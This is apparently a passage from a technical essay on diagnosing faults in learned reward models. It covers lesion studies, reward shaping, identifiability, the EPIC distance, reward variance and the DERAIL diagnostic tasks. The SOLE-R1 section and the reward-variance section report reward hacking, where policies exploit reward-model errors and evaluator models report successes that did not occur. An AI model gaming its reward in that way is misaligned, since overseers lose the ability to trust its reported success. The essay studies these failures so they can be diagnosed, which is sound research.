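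Universality fails as well, because two runs of the same program can end up with quite different trained parts. On the EarlyTerm tasks, for example, some runs of the preference learner matched the expert and others did no better than random. Davies cites Alfonso Caramazza (1986), who argued that researchers may average patients' scores only if the patients' damage is identical in every way that matters to the theory, and that otherwise the averages are "meaningless entities". An average over 15 seeds has the same weakness if the seeds failed for different reasons.

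### Flaws that are there from the start

Like the bug that held $u$ at 0.5, most faults in a reward learner affect training from the first step. Examples include a wrong formula, an unsuitable default setting and a careless rater. The closest human parallel is a developmental disorder rather than an injury to an adult brain.

Psychologists have often treated developmental disorders and adult brain damage as equivalent. If a child with a developmental disorder and an adult with a brain injury both have trouble only with grammar, both cases seem to be evidence for a grammar module. In *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?* (2002), Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith objected that this comparison depends on an assumption they call Residual Normality, which is that development can go wrong in one respect while everything else develops normally. They consider this assumption unsupported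 and think it biases the data that researchers collect, presumably because someone who expects the child's other abilities to be normal has little reason to test them closely.

Temple and Clahsen (2003), in *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children*, replied that no developmental disorder provides evidence of a fundamentally different architecture, and that the available data support Residual Normality. An engineer can check this assumption separately for each flaw by training a second copy of the learner without the flaw and comparing the other parts of the two copies, which is impossible with a child.

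In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, a commentary on the same article, McClelland and Lupyan describe a simulation with two different flaws. They trained a three-layer network to produce the past tense of English verbs, both regular ("like", "liked") and exceptions. In one version, 80% of the connections were missing from the start. Another version had all its connections but imitated a child with a hearing problem. The regular ending is often just a faint "t" or "d", so they erased it from the correct answers 60% of the time.

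| Network | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections missing | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending missed 60% of the time | 38% | 97% |

Each flawed network beats the other on one kind of verb, which satisfies DD2, even though a single network handles both kinds. A psychologist who saw these scores in two groups of children might infer that the brain has one system for rules and another for exceptions. Missing connections hurt performance on exceptions because the network has to recognise particular combinations of sounds to get them right. Performance on regular verbs suffers when the network seldom encounters their ending.

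McClelland and Lupyan don't offer this as a realistic model of any child. They expect that a real hearing problem would also affect some exceptions, so the contrast would be less extreme.

The flaw in the last row comes from the training data, so an engineer who replaced the network and trained the new one on the same data would get the same deficit. Casper and colleagues' example has a flaw of this kind, since the rater recognises the value of option B only 40% of the time.

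### Damage after training

Researchers have also damaged networks after training, as a stroke damages an adult brain. David Plaut did this in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), a well-known study of trouble with reading abstract or concrete words. One patient, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, could read 13% and 67%.

Plaut's network learned to map the letters of 40 words to the features that make up their meanings, using a small layer of hidden units. A set of "clean-up" units then exchanges signals with the meaning units to improve a rough first guess. Concrete words have more features than abstract ones, so the clean-up units help them more. Abstract words depend more on the direct route from the letters.

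Removing connections between the letters and the hidden units mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired performance on concrete words. Yet the network uses both sets of connections for both kinds of word. Glymour's example of naming rectangles and ovals has the same structure.

In the same year, John Bullinaria and Nick Chater reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. They found that double dissociations disappear in networks that spread processing over enough units. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria (2005) explains why the number of units matters. An output unit sums the contributions of all the hidden units and gives one answer if the total is high and another if it is low. Suppose three hidden units contribute +6, −4 and +1, for a total of 3. Losing the first changes the total to −3 and reverses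 the answer. If 300 units contribute 0.01 each, the total is also 3, but losing any one of them barely changes it.

In a very small network, each unit acts as a module for the items that depend on it, so random damage can produce almost any pattern. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units. With 30, many individual contributions were larger than the total they were part of, but with 100, very few were. He concludes that a simulation may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires. Early simulations of double dissociations by Wood in 1978 and Sartori in 1988 were too small by this standard. Larger networks showed only a single dissociation, losing irregular items before regular ones.

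Bullinaria doesn't think the size of the network caused Plaut's result. He accepts that damage in the two places has opposite effects, and says the only disagreement is whether to call those places modules. He half-seriously suggests that researchers stop using the word and just describe what their models do.

He also found an exception to the earlier conclusion. He trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones, and showed them the irregular items more often. Networks learn both regular items and frequent items faster, and at a frequency ratio of about 30 the two effects roughly balanced. Light damage then mostly destroyed regular items, and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. Removing hidden units and removing connections also affected the two kinds of item at different rates, so the right amount of each type of damage produced a crossover.

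This takes careful balancing, but Bullinaria notes that real languages may provide the balance, because irregular words tend to die out or become regular unless people use them often. Training data for a reward learner could have a similar pattern if demonstrators visited the unusual situations most often.

Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tried to reproduce Plaut's result with fewer parts that could serve as modules. Their network has 51 letter units, 113 meaning units and no hidden units. It has only two sets of connections, one from letters to meaning and one among the meaning units. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed 10% to 80% of the connections in one set. They measured how far each network's output was from the correct meanings.

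When they damaged the letter connections, most of the 100 networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units always hurt concrete words more, apart from a few borderline cases. In Plaut's network, according to Malharin and colleagues, damage in either place could occasionally cause either deficit.

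The deficits in both directions are weaker evidence than they seem. Malharin and colleagues counted a double dissociation whenever some networks had a larger error on abstract words and others had a larger error on concrete words. That is at best DD1, which a single resource can produce. Bullinaria's warning about size also applies, because the words have only three or four letters. Only a few active letter units therefore feed each feature directly, and losing one of those connections can have a large effect.

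The one-sided result is more convincing because it held across nearly all the networks and levels of damage. The connections among the meaning units had specialised in concrete words, although nobody had designed them to. Malharin and colleagues call this partial modularity. The network therefore contains something like a component, but its diagram doesn't show what that component does.

### Units and directions

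These simulations removed units or connections, which assumes that a component, if there is one, consists of particular units or connections. Suppose a network has to keep track of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and stores them in two units as

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = a - b.$$

The network's separate parts are directions in the space of possible activity, not single units. The number $a$ is half the sum of the two units and $b$ is half their difference, so deleting either unit destroys both numbers and makes the network appear to have no separate parts. If we instead delete the part of the activity that represents $a$, leaving $h_1 = b$ and $h_2 = -b$, then $b$ is unchanged.

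In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such directions in recurrent networks with 256 units. They trained each network on 11 simple tasks and focused on two that have little in common. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. They searched for two subspaces, or groups of directions, that each carry the information for one task. They then deleted each subspace while the network ran and measured how much accuracy fell on both tasks.

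Their index of double dissociation is the smaller loss on the tasks that the deletions were meant to affect minus the larger loss on the tasks that the deletions were meant to spare. Negative results count as zero. For example, if deleting one subspace lowers performance by 50 percentage points on its own task and 5 on the other, and deleting the other subspace lowers it by 40 and 10, the index is $0.40 - 0.10 = 0.30$. A perfect dissociation would have an index approaching 1.

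The answer depended on what they deleted, and on whether the units used the softplus or the tanh function to turn their input into activity:

| What the researchers deleted | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a more flexible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, even a more thorough search for the right groups of units reached only 0.08. A researcher would conclude from deleting units that the two tasks share all their machinery, but from deleting subspaces that much of it is separate.

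A flexible enough search might find separate parts that don't exist. Saha and colleagues checked for this with a network that judges either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Their learned map gave an average index of 0.261 over ten networks. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts gave 0.0009, and maps they fitted after shuffling the correct answers gave 0.010, so the map's flexibility doesn't explain the result.

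The search also failed, as it should have, for a pair of tasks that required comparing two stimuli either at once or across a delay. The best index for this pair was 0.052 with softplus and 0.000 with tanh. The delayed task needs everything the simpler one does, plus memory, so no damage could impair the simpler task and spare the delayed one. Memory could still be a distinct component, because damage to it would impair only the delayed task. A missing double dissociation is therefore poor evidence that a component doesn't exist.

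The motion and colour networks also show that being able to read information from a network doesn't establish that the network uses it. Saha and colleagues found a single direction that accounted for about 77% of the variation in motion strength, but deleting it changed the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Deleting a subspace of 15 directions lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and barely affected colour. Similarly, if an engineer can read an irrelevant quantity, such as answer length, from a reward model's activity, this doesn't show that the predicted reward depends on it.

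Saha and colleagues report similar separations in larger vision and language models, for instance between grammar and meaning. They tested whether sentences with the same grammar lay close together in one subspace and sentences with the same meaning in another. They did not delete anything in those models, so the evidence that the models use the subspaces separately is weaker.

### Sharing parts and sharing abilities

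Researchers who use the same method to find components can still get different answers if they compare the components in different ways. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, studied five language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose five tasks that depend on the form of language, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and five that need knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital.

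For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task almost alone. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the original sentence but gave every connection outside the circuit the activity from an altered one, such as "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit contains everything relevant, the model should still prefer "are". They scored it as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset},$$

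where $m$ is the performance of the whole model, $m_\emptyset$ its performance on the altered sentence, and $m_C$ its performance with only the circuit intact. This has the same form as DERAIL's normalised score. Each circuit had to reach 0.85, and some needed less than 1% of the model's connections.

Hanna and colleagues then compared the circuits in two ways. They divided the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either, and they also ran each circuit on the other circuits' tasks. The medians were:

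| Pair of tasks | Shared connections | Score on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both about form | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both about knowledge or reasoning | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The tasks about form hardly group together when their circuits are compared by shared connections. But circuits perform better on tasks of their own kind, and a statistical grouping of these scores put all five tasks about form in one cluster. The difference between kinds of task became clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole parts of the model or from single neurons instead of connections. Even so, a circuit typically recovers little more than a tenth of the model's performance on another task of the same kind, so the results are far from showing one shared module for grammar.

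The two measures can disagree because counting connections treats them all as equally important. If two circuits of 100 connections have 20 in common, they share 20 of 180 distinct connections, or 0.11. But if those 20 contribute most to performance on both tasks, each circuit may still handle much of the other's task. Hanna and colleagues consider performance a valid measure for this reason. Performance also seems more relevant to an engineer who wants to know whether one repair would fix two failures of a reward model.

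### Lesions in language models

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to give 11 language models the symptoms of two language disorders. People with Broca's aphasia speak in ungrammatical fragments, and people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients and healthy speakers. They then searched each model for a set of attention heads (the parts that move information between words) whose removal made the model sound like it had one of the disorders when it told the Cinderella story or explained how to make a sandwich.

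The search succeeded for Broca's aphasia in 15 of 22 cases and for Wernicke's in 17. Two other results count against the idea that it found separate components for grammar and meaning. The sets of heads for the two disorders overlapped, typically by 54% of the smaller set, about three times the overlap expected by chance. And when the damaged models answered new prompts, their language was worse in general, but the intended disorder appeared in only 1 of 184 answers.

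The researchers chose the heads for their effect on one answer, so the type of disorder may have depended on details of that answer. An engineer who deletes parts of a reward model until it fails a diagnostic task in a particular way could make the same mistake. Repeating the test on a different task would expose the mistake.

Directions gave a more stable result here too. The researchers calculated the difference between a model's average activity while it read patients' transcripts and while it read healthy speakers' transcripts, then added that difference to an intact model as it wrote. The classifier found the intended disorder in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for the same models with heads removed. This shows that the models represent what each kind of speech is like, but not that normal speech depends on a separate component that the disorder disrupts.

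The outcome of a lesion study can also depend on the model's design, so a result from one model may not hold for another. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to 8 of 64 small networks in every layer. They ranked the parts of each model by how much each part contributed when the model learned to imitate patients with each type of aphasia, and disabled up to 2% of the parts.

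In the ordinary model, the parts for the two disorders had similar roles in grammar tests, and disabling either set eventually lowered the score on a clinical language test by a similar amount. In the mixture-of-experts model, the roles were more distinct, and disabling the parts for Wernicke's aphasia did more harm than disabling the other set. That difference in harm concerns a single overall score, and one set might just be more important, so it is not a double dissociation. The more distinct roles are better evidence that a model's design affects how separable its parts are. A fault that engineers can trace to one part of a mixture-of-experts reward model may therefore be spread throughout an ordinary one.

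### A fault inside a reward model

A learned reward model is clearly a component in the code, because an engineer can replace the whole model with another. Whether a fault inside the model corresponds to a distinct part depends on which parts the engineer considers.

Termination bias is a good example. In GAIL the offset comes from the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward, so it has an obvious location in the code. But a reward network could also learn an unwanted offset of, say, 0.69. Suppose its output is

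$$\hat r = c + \sum_i w_i h_i,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $h_i$ is the activity of hidden unit $i$ and $w_i$ is that unit's weight. The offset could lie entirely in $c$. It could also come from 100 hidden units that are active on every input and contribute 0.0069 each. Deleting one of these units would remove 1% of the offset, along with anything useful the unit does, so a search through the units would find nothing to blame. Subtracting 0.69 from the output would remove the fault in either case.

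Other faults may be harder to separate from useful abilities. If a reward model gives too much credit to long answers, a single direction in its activity might represent length, and an engineer could try deleting it. But the model may use the same direction to recognise thorough answers, which people want. Deleting it would then remove both the fault and the useful ability, and no choice of units or directions would separate them.

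Repairing the reward model, even perfectly, does not change a policy that has already adapted to the old reward. An agent that learned to shuttle back and forth because of the offset will keep doing so after the engineer subtracts the offset. The engineer has to retrain the policy before its behaviour can show whether the repair worked.

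## Is the fault in the learned reward or in the policy?

Evaluating a learned reward by training a policy on it also tests the policy optimiser. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and points out that it can make a correct reward look bad if the optimiser fails to find the behaviour that earns it, or a wrong reward look good if that reward happens to favour the right behaviour in the test environment. In the paper's example, an agent can reach state A, B or C, and the user prefers A to B and B to C. If the learned reward ranks A first but puts C above B, the agent still goes to A and gets a perfect score. The mistake appears only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

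DERAIL has the same weakness, because every score is the return of a learner's final policy. As a safeguard, it includes a control run in which PPO receives the true reward.

### The control on Sort

In Sort, the agent sees four random numbers and has eight steps to put them in order by swapping two at a time. Three swaps are always enough. If $c(s)$ is the number of items in their correct places, the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

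$$r(s, s') = \mathbb{1}[s' \text{ is sorted}] + c(s') - c(s).$$

The agent earns one point for every step that ends with a sorted list. It also gains a point for each item that moves into place and loses a point for each item that moves out of place.

Freire and colleagues found that most learners did reasonably well on Sort but fell short of the expert. PPO also fell short on some seeds, even with the true reward. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward learner scores 0.8. The learned reward would be the likely problem if PPO had scored 1 on every seed. But if PPO sometimes scores 0.8 with the true reward, the learner's score is hardly evidence against its reward, because a learner with a perfect reward could easily score the same.

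The control also tests only one optimiser. The PPO program came from the same library as one of the GAIL implementations. The other reward learners came from three other code bases, so their optimisers may differ from the PPO program in code or settings.

Sort also shows that the form of the reward can affect both the learned reward and the policy. The preference learner did better with a reward that depends only on the state, while AIRL did better with one that also depends on the action. Freire and colleagues suggest that a state-only reward can help because it has fewer parameters to learn, and that a state-action reward can help because it can favour the correct swap directly, which makes the policy easier to learn. A higher return after such a change could therefore come from a more accurate reward or from one that is easier to optimise.

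### Different rewards, same best policy

The term $c(s') - c(s)$ in Sort's reward makes the task easier without changing the best policy. Over an episode, it adds up to the number of items in place at the end minus the number at the start. An agent that sorts the list quickly and leaves it alone ends with all four items in place, which maximizes this sum. Without the term, the agent would get no reward until it had sorted the whole list by luck.

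This is an example of potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They proved that this never changes which policies are best, and neither does multiplying the reward by a positive number. Any other change may do so, unless we know more about the environment. Shaping is harmless because the potentials cancel along a path. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second, after discounting, subtracts it again. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no action can affect that. (If episodes end, the final state needs a potential of zero.)

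Added rewards that aren't based on potentials can teach the wrong behavior. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for driving towards a goal and no penalty for driving away. It drove in circles around the starting point. With potentials, the agent would have lost as much reward driving away from the goal as it gained driving towards it.

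A small example shows how different two equivalent rewards can look. From state A, an agent can go straight to the final state C, or go to B first and then to C. The discount factor is 0.9. A and C have a potential of 0, and B has a potential of −10:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9(−10) − 0 = −9 |
| B to C | 2 | 2 + 0.9(0) + 10 = 12 |

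The route through B is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ under the true reward and $-9 + 0.9 \times 12 = 1.8$ under the shaped one. A demonstrator with either reward goes through B, so no number of demonstrations from this environment can show which reward is right. An engineer who inspected the shaped reward might conclude that the learner had made a serious error about B.

The two rewards are equivalent only at that discount factor. At 0.7, the route through B is worth 1.4 under the true reward and −0.6 under the shaped one, so an agent with the shaped reward would go straight to C. This is a risk if an engineer learns a reward at one discount factor and trains a policy at another, but it also provides a way to tell the rewards apart. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that demonstrations with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently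 different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. They assume that the demonstrator has the same reward throughout and balances it against a preference for randomness, much as in maximum entropy IRL. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for whether two environments differ enough. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a few.

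### Goals and planning errors

All of these results assume that the demonstrator plans well or makes errors of a known kind. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns the reward into a policy, $p(R) = \pi$. Their observer knows $\pi$ perfectly and knows how the environment works.

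Even this observer can't work out the reward, because every possible reward fits the policy when combined with some planner. One such planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Someone who goes from A through B to C may want the larger reward and plan well, may want the exact opposite and plan as badly as possible, or may want nothing and act out of habit. More demonstrations don't help, since a person with the opposite goals and the opposite planner behaves the same way in every environment.

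Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work. Any pair of planner and reward contains the information needed to compute $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. The habit explanation is only slightly longer than $\pi$, and reversing both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length of any explanation. A sensible account of the person has to contain much more, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

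Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible accounts are complicated, but they don't prove it. Their result about simplicity also depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, although they expect it to hold for any reasonable language. I think their most questionable assumption is that a planner can be any function, because nobody seriously considers most of these planners when interpreting a person's behavior.

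Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to use only modest extra assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This does not rule out a person with the opposite goals, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. With known rewards, the observer can first learn how the person plans and then use this to infer the rewards in the other tasks.

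They tested both versions on simulated demonstrators with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, using a neural network to learn the planner. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated a planner, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better. The extra assumptions avoid the impossibility result, but the method needed a better planning network to be useful. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that nobody can realistically remove all the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

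DERAIL's optimal expert makes no planning errors, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to the trained agent. An engineer who only watches the agent cannot tell whether the learned reward $R$ or the policy optimiser is at fault, because any behaviour is compatible with a perfect reward if the optimiser could be broken in any way. However, the engineer can also examine $R$ directly.

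### Measuring the reward directly

The designer of a diagnostic task knows the true reward and can compare it with the learned one without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because the two equivalent rewards in the table differ by 9 on one step and 10 on another. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore such differences. It first converts each reward to a standard form,

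$$C(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m,$$

where $m(x)$ is the average reward for leaving state $x$ with a random action and a random next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over all states. The two middle terms cancel the potentials of $s'$ and $s$, and the last one removes a leftover constant. If all nine pairs of states in the example have equal weight, and steps missing from the table have a true reward of 0, both rewards become 0.37 for A to C, −0.03 for A to B and 1.03 for B to C.

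EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}.$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

Gleave and colleagues tried this on PointMaze, in which an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned several rewards, measured each one's distance from the true reward over steps taken by a random policy, and then trained new policies on each reward. AIRL also produces a policy of its own while it learns the reward, so they scored that policy as well:

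| Reward | EPIC distance | True return of AIRL's own policy | True return of a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | | −5.19 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | | −5.57 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | −5.43 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | −5.05 | −30.7 |

DERAIL scores AIRL by the policy AIRL learns, and both versions of AIRL would have passed this task by that measure. Yet new policies trained on their learned rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps AIRL's own policy took, but not for the steps a new policy tries while it learns. Bad optimisation could also explain the new policies' low returns, but the large EPIC distances are evidence that the rewards were at fault.

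They also moved the wall and trained policies in the new maze. Policies trained on the preference-based reward scored −5.04, better than the −6.59 for policies trained on the true reward. No learned reward can be more accurate than the true one, so this difference must come from policy training or chance.

EPIC can miss errors in a reward when the steps used for the comparison rarely reach them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward except near one remote place, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 over a random policy's steps and nearly zero over an expert's, because both policies rarely or never went there. Policies trained on Mirage got −30.4. Mixing the two sets of steps raised the distance to 0.397. In general, testing a reward on some steps reveals little about its values on others. *Dynamics-Aware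 Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) explains that a very broad test also has a drawback, because it evaluates a learned reward on steps unlike its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

A small distance is also a weaker guarantee than it may seem. Gleave and colleagues proved that it limits how much true return an agent can lose by following the learned reward, even in a new environment, provided that the coverage includes the steps that matter. But the limit grows with the size of the rewards, and *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is "sound", which roughly means that the distance can be tiny even when the loss is very large relative to the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. For example, two opposite rewards can have a distance close to zero if both also give the same enormous value to a step that never happens.

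Constants are a more practical concern for the EarlyTerm tasks. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists adding a constant to every step's reward among the changes that preserve the best policy, and EPIC is designed to ignore such constants. This is right if episodes never end, but in EarlyTerm, adding 2 to every step's reward turns the −1 version into the +1 version and reverses the best policy. An EPIC comparison that covered only the steps before an episode ends would miss termination bias completely. If it also covered the steps afterwards, which have zero reward, the two versions would be opposites, with a distance of 1.

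### An accurate reward can teach slowly

Researchers who train language models usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as human judges. Measuring accuracy also doesn't require training a policy, but accuracy ignores how far apart the rewards are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the size of this gap can matter a great deal.

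Here is an invented example. A language model gives one of four answers to a question, and two reward models score them:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 0.4 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| Poor | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Gibberish | almost 0 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

Model X ranks all six pairs correctly. Model Y ranks the poor answer above the fair one, so its accuracy is 83%. Both models' rewards span the whole range from −1 to 1, but X gives nearly equal rewards to the three answers that the policy produces.

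Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each answer, and a higher number makes that answer likelier. Training on a reward $r$ changes the number for answer $y$ at a rate of $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. If $r^*$ is the true reward, its average therefore rises at a rate of

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2 \, (r^*(y) - \bar r^*)\,(r(y) - \bar r).$$

At the start of training, this is about 0.0011 with X and 0.0416 with Y. Y is less accurate but improves the policy 37 times as fast, because X's rewards differ little among the answers the policy usually gives.

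Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the rewards across the policy's outputs for a prompt. In the example, it is 0.00006 for X and 0.15 for Y. They proved that the minimum time needed for a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The proof covers ordinary language models, but it assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. Their theorems comparing one reward model with another also assume that each output has its own adjustable number, as in the example.

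Razin and colleagues' experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, agreed with the theory. They used an existing reward model in place of human judgement to provide the "true" reward. They trained five reward models to predict it and made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards closer together without changing their order. The sixth had perfect accuracy, but its rewards had a variance of only 0.111, even after all the models were put on the same scale. The other five had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. Training the policy with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training it with less accurate ones.

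Early in training, one of the imperfect models worked better than the true reward, which had a variance of 0.256. This advantage was temporary, because with longer training on an imperfect model, the true reward stopped rising sooner than it did with the true reward as the training signal, and it could fall as the policy exploited the model's errors. The best predictor of early improvement was an average of variance and accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in true reward. The exact correlation doesn't mean much, since it comes from only a few models, including one built to have a low variance.

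Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If the policy in the example produced gibberish half the time, the variance for X would be about 0.99, and training with X would quickly eliminate the gibberish. Razin and colleagues proved that one reward model can work better than another for training some initial policies and worse for others, and they found the same with several real language models. Slow learning can therefore result from the combination of reward model and policy, even if each would work well in a different pairing.

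### Perceived and true success

The researchers behind *SOLE-R1* measured what the policy achieved according to the learned reward as well as what it really achieved. Their reward model estimates a robot's progress towards a goal from video, and they tried it and several rivals on 40 tasks. For each task they compared perceived success, the highest progress that the reward model predicted, with true success, the highest true reward that the robot reached. (Both are averages over attempts.)

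A failed task has low true success. If perceived success is high, the policy has found a way to earn the learned reward without doing the task, which the researchers call reward hacking. In this case the optimiser worked but the reward is wrong. If perceived success is also low, they call the failure signal-limited, meaning that the reward was too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from.

GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, general-purpose models that newer versions have since replaced, mostly failed through reward hacking, while SOLE-R1 mostly failed with low perceived success. In the hand-sorted attempts, reporting a success that hadn't happened was the main error in 42% of the failures with GPT-5 and 9% of those with SOLE-R1. SOLE-R1's most common error, at 34%, was missing a brief event such as the robot first touching an object.

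Changing SOLE-R1's training also changed how it failed. Removing the written reasoning that comes before each estimate made the rewards flatter, and more failures were signal-limited. Removing the realistic failed attempts from the training videos increased reward hacking, because the model then assigned too much reward when the gripper was merely near its target. Success rates alone would have shown that both changes did harm, but not that they called for different repairs.

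High perceived success with low true success is good evidence against the learned reward. Low perceived success is more ambiguous than the name "signal-limited" suggests, because a poor optimiser could fail in the same way on a good reward. The researchers therefore also measured the correlation between predicted and true rewards along each robot's path, and it was low in many of these failures. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. If a robot never gets close to success, the true reward may hardly vary along its path, so small prediction errors could produce a low correlation even with a good reward model.

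Diagnostic tasks can resolve some of this ambiguity because they are often small enough to calculate the highest predicted return that any policy could get. Here are three invented outcomes on EarlyTerm−, where the best policy leaves after two steps:

| Learned reward per step | Steps taken | Predicted return | Highest possible predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | −10 |
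| −0.5 | 10 | −5 | −1 | −10 |
| +0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 |

The first two agents behave identically, so DERAIL would give them the same score. But the first gets the highest return that its learned reward allows, so the reward is at fault. The second has a suitable reward but gets much less return than it could, so the policy optimiser is at fault. The third agent has both faults, but they cancel out, so it gets a perfect score.

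## What does passing a diagnostic show?

The last agent in that table gets a perfect score on EarlyTerm− despite a wrong reward and a poor optimiser, so a pass needs as much interpretation as a failure. Freire and colleagues hope that a learner that passes every task in a broad suite will also do well on general tasks, but they did not test their learners on larger tasks.

A pass could mean that a particular bug is absent on this task, that the learner has the capacity the task is meant to test, or that the learner will succeed elsewhere. Behavioural cloning on RiskyPath shows that the first can be true without the other two. It can pass by copying the expert's first action, which is always the safe one. It can't have the flaw that RiskyPath exposes in maximum entropy IRL, because it doesn't model whole trajectories. But it doesn't account for the gamble's probabilities either, so the pass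 is no evidence that it can handle chance. If state 3 gave a reward of 1 instead of −100, the gamble would always yield 4 and the safe route 3, but without new demonstrations the agent would keep taking the safe route.

### Behavioural cloning on three tasks

In ProcGoal, the agent starts at a random position on a large grid, ten steps from a goal. It sees its own coordinates and the goal's, and it can move in four directions or stay put. Freire and colleagues class this as a test of generalisation because the demonstrations cover so few starting states. Each of the 20,201 starting positions has 40 possible goals, which gives about 808,000 combinations. The expert data contains 500,000 steps in episodes of 30, so the episodes start from at most 2% of these combinations. Behavioural cloning still reached the expert's level, while most other learners got lower scores that varied a lot between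 seeds.

Behavioural cloning did about as badly as random behaviour on Parabola and Sort. DERAIL lists Parabola as a test of continuous control, but Freire and colleagues attribute both failures to poor generalisation. They conjecture that reward learners handle new states better than behavioural cloning does because they have a built-in tendency towards goal-directed behaviour. They suggest that ProcGoal may be easier because its states and actions are discrete.

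ProcGoal is also easier than one would expect from the number of starting states, because the best move depends only on the offset between the agent and the goal. There are only 221 offsets within ten steps, and on average the expert passes through each of them hundreds of times. A network that learns to compare the agent's coordinates with the goal's can therefore act correctly in a part of the grid it has never seen. Placing the goal up to 20 steps away would be a harder test, since 620 of the 841 possible offsets would be new.

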